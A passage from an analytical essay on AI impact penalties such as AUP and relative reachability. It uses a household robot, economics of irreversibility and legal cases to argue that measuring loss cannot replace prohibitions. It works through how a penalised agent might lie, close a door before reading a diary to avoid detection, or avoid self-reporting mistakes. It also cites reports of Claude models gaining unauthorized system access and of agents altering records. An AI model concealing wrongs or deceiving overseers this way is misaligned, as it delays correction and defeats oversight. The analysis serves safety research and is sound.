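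Nobody can expect an agent to avoid lying if it has no idea that lying might be wrong, so some loss before the correction is unavoidable in that case. An agent with a slight suspicion could do better. If the robot thought there was a 1 in 50 chance that the correct goal subtracts 1 for each lie, it would expect each lie to lower its score by 0.02. That's more than the 0.01 it gains by ending the conversation early, so it would tell the truth. AUP can't include such a suspicion when its auxiliary rewards depend only on the state.

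### Auxiliary rewards for actions

AUP's definition lets auxiliary rewards depend on the action, so the obvious fix is to draw a separate random number for each state-action pair instead of for each state. The immediate rewards for lying and for doing nothing would then usually differ instead of canceling.

Let $X$ be the random reward for lying and $Y$ the random reward for doing nothing, both drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The lie leaves the state as it was, so the discounted future values still cancel, and the penalty from this auxiliary reward is $|X-Y|$. On average it is

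$$\mathbb{E}|X-Y| = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 |x-y|\,dx\,dy = \frac{1}{3}$$

So lying is now penalized, but unfortunately so are answering honestly, humming, and anything else the robot might do that leaves the state unchanged, because the same calculation applies to all of them. With 30 auxiliary rewards, each of these acts gets an unscaled penalty of about 10, give or take 1.3. The lie and the honest answer are equally likely to get the larger penalty.

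The more rewards the designers draw, the closer the average penalty for each act gets to 1/3, and the harder it becomes to tell the lie from the truth.

Random rewards work better for lost options than for individual actions because one loss affects many goals at once. A random reward for lying is unrelated to the rewards for other acts or to anything the householder cares about.

Turner came across this effect in his essay, where the auxiliary goals covered histories of actions and observations, so some of them rewarded particular actions for their own sake. He called the result a "deontological penalty" for doing anything other than nothing. "Deontological" means judging an act by the act itself instead of by its results. He expected this penalty to fall equally on all actions and the scaling to smooth it out. That makes sense for measuring impact, since an equal penalty on every action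 doesn't help identify which ones have large effects. It also means that the part of the formula that could have included a rule about acts adds only noise.

Designers could deliberately choose an auxiliary reward that penalizes lying, but the penalty would be too small to stop the robot from lying to gain 0.01. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step without a lie and 0 for a step with one, then before scaling the lie gets a penalty of 1 and the honest answer gets 0. But a lie loses only one step's reward out of a long future. With $\gamma = 0.996$, never lying is worth 250 by this auxiliary reward, so after scaling, with $\lambda = 0.67$, each lie lowers the robot's reward by less than 0.003. Designers who can write this auxiliary reward also already know the rule, so they could simply forbid lying.

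### Disapproval as a penalty

Turner had a more promising reply, which relies on people's tendency to switch off machines that misbehave. An agent that is off can't achieve any goal, so any act that changes the chance of a shutdown changes all the auxiliary values at once. In one of the essay's examples, the agent is certain that a human will turn it off, and it could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. The penalty for doing so is larger than anything it could gain, so it lets the human turn it off.

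The essay suggests that people could commit in advance to leaving the agent on until a set period ends, a failsafe trips, or they see it behave badly. This would give the agent what Turner calls an "approval incentive". He also points out that an agent is never certain how people will react, so almost anything it does slightly changes the probability of shutdown. He speculates that the agent would therefore be far less likely to do things people might disapprove of, and would acquire "a limited degree of value awareness" without anyone describing values to it.

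This reply is stronger than adding random rewards for actions because it brings in relevant information. The householder never wrote down a rule about her diary, but she would be furious to find the robot reading it, so a robot that can predict her fury knows something about the rule.

The robot needs a richer model of the house for this, because the 22 states don't include an off-switch or what the householder knows. It must also look far enough ahead to see her react. Turner and colleagues give an example with an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. When they compare disabling the off-switch with doing nothing for one step, the penalty is only 1, because an agent pursuing that reward would disable the switch at the next step anyway. If they compared it with being switched off, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 with $\gamma = 0.996$. The essay's long-term penalty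 deals with this by assuming that the agent acts and then does nothing for a long time, which gives people a chance to respond.

Suppose the robot can do all this, and reading the diary raises the chance of a shutdown from zero to $q$. Every auxiliary value falls by about a fraction $q$, so the scaled penalty is about $q$, and the robot loses $\lambda q$. If reading the diary gains it $g$ on its task, it will go ahead when

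$$q < \frac{g}{\lambda}$$

With $g = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.67$, the threshold is about 1.5%, above which the robot leaves the diary alone. Turner described the same behavior when he wrote that the agent will have small, bad impacts only if it is "practically sure we won't find out". He meant this as reassurance, which it is for wrongs that people are likely to see.

But $q$ is the chance that the householder notices times the chance that she then switches the robot off. How wrong the act is affects $q$ only by changing how likely she is to switch it off. If each chance is 10%, $q$ is 1%, so the robot reads the diary.

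People often respond to a small wrong with something milder than shutting the machine down. After the false tip and its other cases, Anthropic said it was modifying its training. Turner points out in the essay that AUP gives an agent no reason to prefer or resist changes to its main goal, since those changes don't affect how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals. This is useful because designers don't want the agent to fight a correction. But it also means that AUP doesn't penalize a wrong if the only consequence is that the designers rewrite the agent's main goal.

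The robot also has two ways to lower $q$. It can leave the diary alone, or it can make sure that nobody sees it reading. The formula gives it equal credit for both.

AUP does discourage some cover-ups, depending on when they happen. Suppose reading the diary with the bedroom door open carries a 30% chance of shutdown. The robot loses 0.20 for reading it. If it then destroys the evidence, it loses about another 0.29, because doing nothing at that point would leave a 30% chance of shutdown, and destroying the evidence removes it. The essay gives a similar example in which an agent that didn't expect a shutdown sees a human getting the off-switch ready. From that moment, shutdown is the default, and the agent would be penalized for avoiding it.

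However, the robot could close the bedroom door first. Nobody switches off a robot for standing idle behind a closed door, so closing it carries almost no penalty. Reading the diary then carries almost no penalty, because it no longer risks shutdown. The robot loses 0.49 if it reads first and hides the evidence afterwards, but almost nothing if it closes the door first.

Turner recognized the problem and listed concealment among the tactics that could game his penalty. He proposed intent verification, which adds a penalty for any action that doesn't make the agent's own task more achievable than doing nothing would. Closing the bedroom door doesn't help to bake bread, so intent verification should penalize it. The test depends on dividing behavior into very small actions, since a broad action such as going to the store to buy food could include something else. Turner admitted that the test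 might be too strict, and it would penalize the robot for dusting a shelf. It also misses wrongs that help with the task, such as a lie that gets the robot back to its baking sooner.

### Lies that delay the correction

Deception has a further effect that reading a diary doesn't have. Suppose the robot does something wrong at every step, losing $\ell$ each time by the correct goal, and the householder has a probability $p$ of finding out at each step and correcting it. The average wait is $1/p$ steps, so without discounting the expected loss before the correction is

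$$\frac{\ell}{p}$$

With $\ell = 1$ and $p = 0.002$, the expected loss is 500, as before. Reading the diary increases $\ell$ but doesn't change $p$, while denying having read it lowers $p$. If the robot's denials prevent nine discoveries out of ten, $p$ falls to 0.0002 and the expected loss rises to 5,000. The denials also prolong any other mistake the householder would have discovered at the same time, including mistakes the robot made in good faith.

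The lie doesn't change the robot's options. The householder can still switch it off and give it a better goal, and the robot can still pursue that goal as well as before. Turner and colleagues wanted people to "remain able to implement the correction", and she is, but she doesn't know there is anything to correct. The insurance argument depends on somebody eventually making the correction, and a lie can reduce the chance of that without making any state unreachable.

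Discovery can be slow even when nobody hides anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in any of the four cases. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

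So a delay of about seven months can happen even when nobody tampers with the records, and an agent that did tamper with them could make the delay much longer. Anthropic's separate case studies of AI agents acting against their users' instructions describe agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. All of these interfere with the evidence developers would use to find a mistake.

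AUP can penalize a lie that prevents a shutdown, but only if doing nothing would have led to one. Suppose the householder asks the robot whether it has been in her bedroom, and it has. There is a 1% chance that she switches it off if it denies this, and a 40% chance if it admits it. The penalty for each answer depends on what she would have done if the robot had stayed silent. The table gives the approximate penalties with $\lambda = 0.67$, assuming the robot looks far enough ahead to predict her reaction.

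| If the robot stayed silent | Cost of denying it | Cost of admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| She would drop the matter (1% chance of shutdown) | 0 | 0.26 |
| She would investigate (40% chance of shutdown) | 0.44 | 0 |

In the second row, AUP works as Turner and colleagues intended. The denial saves the robot from a likely shutdown, and AUP penalizes the resulting increase in what the robot can achieve. In the first row, the lie carries no penalty, but AUP heavily penalizes the honest answer because it puts the robot at risk. Even when nobody has asked a question, a robot that reports its own mistake raises its chance of being shut down, so AUP penalizes the report, although it is the quickest way for the designers to learn that the goal needs correcting.

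## Why a harmless act that cannot be undone is penalised

Unlike reading the diary, baking the ordered bread is permitted and uses flour that the robot can't replace. Suppose the householder is expecting guests and orders a batch that takes all ten units of flour. Relative reachability penalises baking this batch more than smashing the vase, a family heirloom.

### Counting the states that remain

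Without discounting, relative reachability measures the share of all states that the robot could have reached by doing nothing and now can't. The flour stock only goes down, so a robot with $f$ units left can still reach $f+1$ flour levels. An intact vase can stay intact or break, which doubles the count. The number of reachable states is therefore

$$(f+1)\times v$$

where $v$ is 2 if the vase is intact and 1 if it is broken. The table compares this count with a simpler description, in which the designers record the flour only as "some" or "none".

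| Act | States left, flour from 0 to 10 | Share lost | States left, flour "some" or "none" | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 22 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| Using one unit of flour | 20 | 9% | 4 | 0% |
| Breaking the vase | 11 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| Using all the flour, as ordered | 2 | 91% | 2 | 50% |

In the detailed description, the penalty for the ordered baking is nearly twice the penalty for breaking the heirloom vase. The penalty for using $k$ units is $k/11$, so even an order for six units incurs a larger penalty than breaking the vase. Adding the bread to the description wouldn't offset the loss, because the robot could already reach the states with bread before it started baking.

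The simpler description changes the ranking, although the kitchen is the same. A single loaf now carries no penalty, and the full order carries the same penalty as the vase. If the designers instead recorded the flour to the nearest tenth of a unit, the penalty for the full order would be 99%. The penalty for the vase is 50% however precisely the flour is measured, because the vase has two possible conditions. The penalty depends on how many states the designers chose to distinguish. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a penalty on the mass of a chemical plant's waste does not depend on whether the waste is toxic.

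Designers could try to fix this by describing consumable supplies coarsely. Lindner and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's advice against very fine-grained descriptions, but they warn that a more advanced system might become more capable by changing its own description of the world. The designers would then have no control over the level of detail.

Baking also weakens the protection of the vase. Once the flour is gone, the robot can reach only two states, and breaking the vase removes one of them. That is a loss of 1 state out of 22, or about 5%, compared with 50% when the cupboard was full.

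AUP puts the three acts in the same order. A random auxiliary reward gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and a patient robot goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. With $n$ states to choose from, the best number is on average

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is 22/23 if the robot does nothing, 20/21 if it uses one unit of flour, 11/12 if it breaks the vase and 2/3 if it bakes the whole order. Compared with doing nothing, the losses are about 0.4%, 4% and 30%, so the loss from the ordered baking is now about seven times the loss from breaking the vase. AUP avoids the problem with the vase after baking because it divides by what the robot can still attain, whereas relative reachability always divides by the original 22 states. With the flour gone, the loss from breaking the vase would be about 25% under AUP.

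### Why spending resources counts as impact

Turner deliberately made AUP count this kind of loss. He argued that an agent has an impact when it devotes a lot of resources to its own goal, because those resources are no longer available for other goals. Making one paperclip has little impact, since the agent still has plenty of energy left. Turning the whole planet into paperclips has an enormous impact, partly because nobody can get the energy back.

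This reasoning also applies to the flour. Once it is in the bread, nobody can use it for pancakes or a birthday cake, whether or not the householder asked for the bread.

Turner also proved that an agent cannot do useful work without some penalty. In the version of AUP that considers every goal a computer could evaluate, an action that changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal must also change how well it can pursue at least one other goal. So baking is penalised if it helps the robot with its task more than doing nothing would. The agent can still work, but only on tasks worth more than the penalty.

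The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. A penalty that reflects opportunity costs is reasonable for a robot that might be wasting flour. The same penalty is a less reasonable measure of how likely the act is to be forbidden, because most ordinary jobs use something up.

### The egg and the burning kitchen

An all-or-nothing bonus for still being able to return to the start works even worse when a task uses up supplies. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent making an omelette loses the whole bonus when it breaks an egg, and it would lose no more by setting the kitchen on fire.

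The household robot would lose the bonus with its first unit of flour, and it could then smash the vase at no extra cost.

Relative reachability distinguishes the egg from the fire, since burning a kitchen makes far more states unreachable than breaking an egg. Krakovna and colleagues then rely on the size of the task reward to separate intended effects from side effects. Walking through a vase instead of around it saves an agent only a little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to prevent that. The same penalty shouldn't stop the agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, because it can't make one otherwise.

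This works when the intended act has a large reward and the side effect brings only a small gain. The full bread order is harder because it has both the larger reward and the larger penalty. By default, the formula gives every state the same weight, but Krakovna and colleagues note that people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. With the right weights, losing an intact vase could carry a larger penalty than losing ten levels of flour.

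### When finishing the task has the largest penalty

In the AUP gridworlds, finishing the task received the highest penalty of any permitted act. Turner and colleagues report that agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching the goal, even though the worlds differed and the auxiliary rewards were random.

Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer attain anything else, and its net reward is $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.67$ the agent gains 0.33 by finishing, but with $\lambda = 1.1$ it would lose 0.1, so it avoids the goal.

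When the auxiliary rewards are positive, the scaled penalty for losing attainable value cannot exceed 1. Finishing the task therefore counts as the greatest possible loss. The penalty for this last step is the same whether the agent has walked around a crate or wedged it permanently into a corner, so only the penalties on earlier steps can distinguish the two.

Lowering $\lambda$ lets the agent finish, but it also weakens the other protections. In the crate world, the agent began to cause side effects when $\lambda$ was small. In the world with the off-switch, the version of AUP that learned without a world model left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. If a designer raised $\lambda$ that far to protect the switch, the agent would not complete any task that ended the episode.

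This penalty arises partly because the simulation ends when the agent reaches its goal, whereas a real household robot would keep operating after it baked the bread. The future-task reward avoids the problem by assuming that the next task starts wherever the current one finishes. Designers could do something similar for AUP by letting the simulation continue after the agent reaches its goal. That would remove the penalty for finishing but not the penalty for using supplies, because the flour would still be gone.

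### What the flour might have been worth

A good argument for penalizing even permitted uses of flour comes from economics and long predates AUP. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an economic activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefit, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity to some extent. The effect depends on what people may learn later. If someone clears a forest today and discovers tomorrow that it was valuable, the discovery comes too late.

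The same reasoning applies to the flour. Suppose the ordered bread is worth 3 to the householder, whether she gets it today or tomorrow. There is a 20% chance that somebody will ask her for a wedding cake, which would need all the flour and be worth 10 to her. She will know by tomorrow.

| Plan | Cake needed (20%) | No cake needed (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake the bread now | 3 | 3 | 3 |
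| Keep the flour for a cake, whatever happens | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait until tomorrow, then choose | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |

If the robot had to commit today, it should bake the bread, because 3 is more than 2. But it can wait, and then it gets 10 in one case and 3 in the other, which averages $0.2\times10+0.8\times3=4.4$. Using the flour today is therefore a mistake, even though bread is probably the best use for it.

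The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, works through the same choice for a forest that could become farmland. Quasi-option value is what people gain by delaying an irreversible decision until they know more. The chapter defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate choices, which for the flour is $4.4-3=1.4$.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, reaches the same number by calculating a "quasi-option tax", which is the expected loss in the cases where the decision-maker would reverse the act if that were possible. The householder would want her flour back only if she needed the cake, and she would then have lost $10-3=7$. That happens 20% of the time, so the tax is $0.2\times7=1.4$.

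A charge for using flour can therefore be correct even if nobody objects to bread. But the robot should still bake if the benefit of baking now exceeds the charge. Suppose the guests are coming tonight, so the bread is worth 5 today and only 3 tomorrow. Waiting is still worth 4.4, so the robot should bake now. The extra 2 from having the bread today is more than the charge of 1.4.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defend this distinction against the economist A. M. Freeman. They argue that he confused the penalty, which is always positive in their model, with the overall advantage of preserving something, which can be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's explanation that irreversibility works "to reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". A sufficiently valuable use can therefore justify incurring the penalty. Treating the penalty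 as a prohibition would stop the robot from baking for tonight's guests.

### How an impact penalty differs from this price

The economists' charge depends on whether useful information is coming. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. If the householder has only a 50% chance of hearing about the cake before the robot has to decide, waiting is worth $0.5\times4.4+0.5\times3=3.7$, and the charge falls from 1.4 to 0.7. The charge falls to zero when she learns that nobody wants a cake.

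Relative reachability has no such adjustment. Baking the full order loses 91% of the states today and still loses 91% tomorrow, after the householder has confirmed that she doesn't need the flour for anything else. Whether or not the penalty stops the robot from baking, it gives the robot no reason to find out if someone needs the flour. A robot that used the economists' calculation would ask her, much as some deployed software agents request approval before acting. It should be willing to give up as much as 1.4 to get the answer.

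The economists also count only the futures in which someone would want to undo the decision. Relative reachability counts every lost state equally, including states with four or seven units of flour that nobody would miss, so we can't tell from its count whether 91% is the right penalty for the bread. An agent using the future-task reward could get closer if it updated the probability of each task as it learned, instead of treating all tasks as equally likely.

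Sometimes people can learn only by acting, which strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. Similarly, if the householder doesn't know whether her old flour still rises, the robot should bake a small test loaf, even though that uses flour too. Fisher and Hanemann think learning about environmental costs requires this less often, since scientists can usually study them without developing the land first.

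Graham-Tomasi's more general model also allows partial development. When each additional unit of development brings a smaller benefit, people who expect to learn more should develop less at first, but they needn't hold off completely. For the robot, that might mean baking half the order today.

Evidence about the size of these penalties in practice is limited. In an estimate for tropical forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as the forests' worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to learn more averaged over 75% of what they would pay for the improvements. So designers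 have no standard penalty for irreversible acts to build into a robot.

### Choosing λ

In an impact penalty, $\lambda$ multiplies the share of lost states, which Lindner and colleagues describe as a unit conversion between the penalty and the reward. Penalising the full bread order by 1.4 requires $\lambda = 1.4/0.91$, or about 1.5. The penalty for breaking the vase when the cupboard is full is then about 0.8.

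If the heirloom is worth 50 to the householder, that penalty is far too small. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 makes the penalty for the vase right, but it also raises the penalty for the bread to 91. The bread is worth only 3, so the robot would never bake the order. Adjusting $\lambda$ can correct either penalty but not both, because it can't change their ratio, which comes from the number of states.

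Designers don't necessarily need correct prices, as long as the robot behaves well. Suppose the vase stands between the robot and the oven, and smashing it would save a detour worth 0.2. The robot compares three plans, with the total penalty measured by relative reachability:

- do nothing, which is worth 0;
- go around the vase and bake, which is worth $3-\tfrac{20}{22}\lambda$;
- smash the vase and bake, which is worth $3.2-\tfrac{21}{22}\lambda$.

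The robot will go around the vase and bake only if $\lambda$ is below 3.3, since otherwise it prefers to do nothing. But it prefers the detour to smashing the vase only if $\lambda$ is above 4.4, because smashing the vase as well as using all the flour loses only one more state. No value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions. With the flour recorded as "some" or "none", any value between 0.8 and 6 would work. Whether a good $\lambda$ exists therefore depends on how the designers choose to describe the flour.

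The usual advice is to begin with a $\lambda$ so high that the agent does nothing and reduce it until the agent does its job. Turner and colleagues suggest that this lowers the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues warn that if the designers reduce $\lambda$ in fixed steps, they may jump from a value that causes inaction to one that causes harm. Smaller steps wouldn't help in the detailed description of the kitchen, because the robot does nothing until $\lambda$ falls to about 3.35, and then it smashes the vase and bakes the bread.

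Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that the procedure assumes a smooth transition from a safe but useless agent to a harmful but effective one, with a safe and effective range in between. Even if that range exists, it may be hard to find, or it may change over time. The designers may also misjudge whether they are still inside it, because the agent might foresee long-term effects that they don't. Turner acknowledged a similar difficulty with his proposal to start with a small impact budget and increase it slowly. Nobody knows which new plans a larger budget allows until they try it, so he advised stopping as soon as the agent is useful.

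The weight is easier to choose in simulations, because researchers can tune it against a score that already includes the side effects. The household robot's designers have no such score, because it would have to include the householder's rules, which they failed to write down.

Turner and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the designers' belief about how wrong their reward might be. This interpretation has a related problem, because the designers may be almost certain about the bread order and very unsure about everything else in the house. With only one $\lambda$, their doubts about everything else also make the robot more reluctant to bake the bread.

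Naiff and Goel suggest treating value and impact as separate quantities, like return and risk in investing. They would stop an agent from taking high-impact actions whose value is low or very uncertain. Their example is restraining someone who might commit a crime, because the restraint has a large effect and a doubtful benefit. By this standard, the robot could bake the bread because the householder has clearly asked for it. It would leave the vase alone if it judged the smashing as a separate act, since the 50% loss would bring a gain of only 0.2.

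## The case from law and ethics that wrongs and losses are different things

The householder's order shows that she values the bread, but a lawyer would care more that it gives the robot permission to use her flour. The robot can then empty the cupboard without wronging anyone, whereas taking a single cupful without permission would be wrong even if she never missed it.

Lawyers in the common law, the tradition built from judges' past decisions, have Latin phrases for a wrong without a loss and a loss without a wrong. *Injuria sine damno* means a violated right without a loss, as when the robot reads the diary. *Damnum sine injuria* means a loss without a violated right, as when it uses up the flour on an order. On this view, no measure of loss can stand in for a prohibition, however well the designers choose the baseline or describe the state, because a loss is a fact about what someone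 ends up with and a prohibition concerns what someone else was entitled to do.

### A refused vote and a prisoner's letters

Matthew Ashby tried to vote in a parliamentary election at Aylesbury, but William White, one of the constables running the election, refused to let him. Ashby sued and a jury awarded him £5, but the Court of Queen's Bench gave judgment for the constables, according to British History Online's *The first parliament of Queen Anne*, a record of House of Commons debates. The House of Lords reversed that judgment and let Ashby recover his damages.

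The judges in *Ashby v White* (1703) disagreed about whether Ashby had lost anything. Justice Powell thought he had no claim because he had suffered "no hurt or damage". Chief Justice Holt, who dissented, replied that every injury "imports a damage", even one that "does not cost the party one farthing". By "injury" he meant the violation of a right. Holt added in his opinion, reprinted in *Records of Judicial Cases (1691-1710)*, that it made no difference whether Ashby's candidate won or was likely to win.

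Suppose Ashby's candidates won by 50 votes anyway. Refusing his vote would then have made no difference to who sat in Parliament or what Parliament could do. An impact penalty calculated from those facts would be zero, but White would still have denied Ashby his vote.

Holt applied the same reasoning to smaller wrongs. In a passage quoted in *Searles v Cronk* (New York, 1869), he wrote that a landowner can sue someone for riding over his ground without damaging it, and that a man can sue over a cuff on the ear that doesn't cost him even "a little diachylon", a medicinal plaster. The American judge Joseph Story agreed in *Webb v Portland Manufacturing Co* (1838), writing that someone who proves a wrong but no other damage is entitled to nominal damages, a token sum. AUP and relative reachability have no equivalent penalty for a wrong that causes no other damage.

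*Ashby v White* is an imperfect test of the principle because the judges were also arguing about who should hear the complaint. Mr. Brewer, a member of the Commons who opposed the Lords' decision, said the judges had rejected the claim mainly because only the Commons could decide who had the right to vote.

Later courts have not always followed Holt either. In *Watkins v Home Office*, a case much like the robot and the diary, prison officers opened and read a prisoner's legally protected letters. The government argued that he had suffered no loss. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2004 that he didn't need to prove any loss, but the House of Lords reversed this in 2006. It held that people who sue officials for abusing their powers, under the tort of misfeasance in public office, must prove material damage.

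The Lords decided only that this kind of lawsuit needs a loss, not that the officers were free to read the letters. An act can be forbidden even when nobody can win compensation for it, so the case is weaker evidence against Holt's distinction than it first appears. It does show that judges sometimes require a loss before ordering a remedy.

### A rival school and a town's water

In 1410, two grammar school masters in Gloucester sued a third who had opened a school in the same town. They had charged 40 or 24 pence a quarter for each child, and the competition forced them down to 12, according to Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval law reports. Justice Hankford replied that there can be damage without a violated right. Justice Hill added that teaching children was virtuous and charitable. The two masters won nothing and had to pay a penalty for their failed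 claim.

Hankford compared the schools to mills. If someone builds a mill near mine, I may lose profit, but I have no claim against him unless he stops the water from reaching my mill. I could lose the same profit either way, so I couldn't tell from the loss whether he had wronged me. As in Ashby's case, jurisdiction complicated the decision, because Chief Justice Thirning considered education a spiritual matter that his court couldn't try.

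In *Bradford v Pickles* (1895), the loss fell on a whole town. Bradford got much of its water from springs fed by seepage through higher land that belonged to a Mr. Pickles. In 1892 he began to dig a shaft and a tunnel there, which sometimes discolored the water and reduced the supply. If he had continued, he would have reduced it considerably and permanently. Pickles said he was draining the ground to work his minerals, but the town said he wanted to force it to buy him out.

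The House of Lords ruled for Pickles and held that his motive was irrelevant. Landowners were entitled to take water that seeped through their own land in no definite channel, and the town had never bought that right from him. Lord Macnaghten conceded that Pickles might be "churlish, selfish, and grasping", but thought that only the act mattered.

The Lords also held that a local law protecting the springs covered water only once it had reached them. Pickles could therefore take a gallon from under his own land, but taking the same gallon from the town's pipes would have been illegal, even though Bradford would lose a gallon either way. A penalty on reducing the town's supply would treat the two acts alike unless its designers also specified whose water it was.

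### Rights as limits and rights as goals

Designers could respond by penalizing violated rights instead of lost options. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to think this would still differ from a prohibition. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he distinguished between treating rights as goals and as limits on action, which he called side constraints. Someone who treats rights as goals tries to minimize the total number of violations, whoever commits them, while someone who treats them as limits doesn't violate them even to prevent more violations by others.

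In Nozick's example, a mob is killing people and burning their homes, and punishing an innocent person would help calm it. The punishment would reduce the total number of rights violations, but a side constraint forbids it because it would violate the innocent person's rights.

In a milder version, five guests are about to lie to the householder about a surprise party, and the household robot can prevent this by falsely telling them that she already knows.

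| | Lies told by the robot | Lies told by guests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot lies | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot tells the truth | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The robot will lie if the designers add a count of all lies to the state and penalize the total, but it will tell the truth if they instead constrain its own lies to zero. Recording wrongs in the state therefore lets the designers penalize them, but doesn't by itself produce the rule that the robot must not lie.

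Strict limits have their own difficulties. Nozick left open whether someone may violate a side constraint to prevent a catastrophe. David Sobel argues in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* that if people had equally powerful protection against trivial and serious infringements of their rights, too many acts would be impermissible. One of his examples is trivial pollution. Under such a rule, the robot might not be allowed to light the oven if a little smoke would drift next door.

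This is a good reason to protect some rights more strongly than others, and the size of the loss may help us decide how strongly. But the size of the loss doesn't determine whether a right exists. The Gloucester masters lost at least half their fee for each child, and the court still found that the new school hadn't violated their rights.

### A nap in someone else's bed

The best-known attempt to base prohibitions on loss is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, summarizes it as the view that the state may interfere with people's choices only if those choices harm or risk harming others. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that the principle fails to account for a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit.

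Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out and taking a nap in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, and he puts his own clean sheets over yours, wears a hairnet and leaves no trace. You are no worse off afterwards, and if the same effects had come about in some other way, you would have no complaint against him. He concludes that your objection is to the trespass itself.

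He proposes replacing the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's remark that each individual is sovereign over their body and mind. Under this principle, people should be in charge of what belongs to them, so someone can wrong you by using your things without permission as well as by damaging them.

This principle also explains the Gloucester case. The new schoolmaster took pupils whom the other masters had hoped to teach, but he didn't use or damage anything those masters owned. The householder owns the diary, so the robot wrongs her by reading it.

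Someone who thinks that every wrong involves a loss can reply that you did lose something because of the nap. You were entitled to decide who slept in your bed, and for an hour somebody else decided. You lost control over something that was yours, even if you never found out. Holt's opinion can support this reply, since he said that Ashby's being "hindered of his rights" was itself a damage.

Another reply is that if everyone were free to nap in empty houses, people would buy stronger locks and worry about leaving home. These are ordinary losses that count under the harm principle. They may justify a law against trespass, but they don't help an impact penalty much, because the penalty compares one act with doing nothing, and one undetected nap causes neither loss.

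The reply about control is more promising because it applies to every nap, and designers might be able to measure control by the options an owner loses. But they would have to decide which losses of control to count. The Gloucester masters lost control over who taught the town's children, and Bradford lost control over how much water reached its springs. To count your loss but not theirs, we need to know that you owned the bed, but that the masters didn't own the pupils and Bradford didn't own the seeping water.

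We could define loss to include any violation of a right, so that every wrong would involve a loss. But the designers couldn't calculate that loss without first knowing the rights they had failed to write down.

### Do people believe in harmless wrongs?

Psychologists disagree about whether people ever judge an act wrong without seeing a victim. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tested this in a 1993 study of 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. They used stories about offensive acts that seemed to hurt nobody, such as a woman cleaning her bathroom with an old national flag, or a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. They asked, among other things, whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it.

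Students at elite universities mostly saw the acts as matters of social convention or personal preference. Most of the other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them on moral grounds. Among these participants, emotional reactions predicted moral judgments better than claims of harm did.

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward challenged this interpretation in 2014 with five studies. In the first, participants judged whether various acts had victims, and some had to answer quickly. They saw victims even in supposedly harmless wrongs, especially under time pressure. This suggests they weren't just inventing victims afterwards to justify their disapproval. In the other studies, thinking about such wrongs brought ideas of harm to mind and led participants to perceive more suffering.

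These results weaken the claim that people think of some wrongs as completely harmless. They don't show that the acts caused a loss, because Gray and colleagues measured what participants perceived. Gray and colleagues propose that people who think an act is wrong automatically look for someone who suffered from it. If so, how much harm people perceive depends partly on the judgment that designers want to predict, and a robot that measured only changes in the house would miss the perceived harm.

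Unlike the stories, the diary and the nap also involve using something that belongs to a person who hasn't given permission. Nobody else has an obvious claim over a woman's own flag, so someone could see nothing wrong with the flag story and still object to the nap.

### A formal definition of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), give a definition that is closer to everyday ideas of harm than a count of reachable states. They ask how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action. For an action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

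$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\; U(\bar a,x,Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\big)\,\middle|\,a,x,y\right]$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced in the same case, and $U$ is the person's utility, which represents how well off they are. The default action serves as the baseline. As in relative reachability, only losses count, but they are the person's losses rather than the agent's.

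Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, because half of the patients whom treatment 1 doesn't help recover anyway:

$$0.6 + 0.4\times0.5 = 0.8$$

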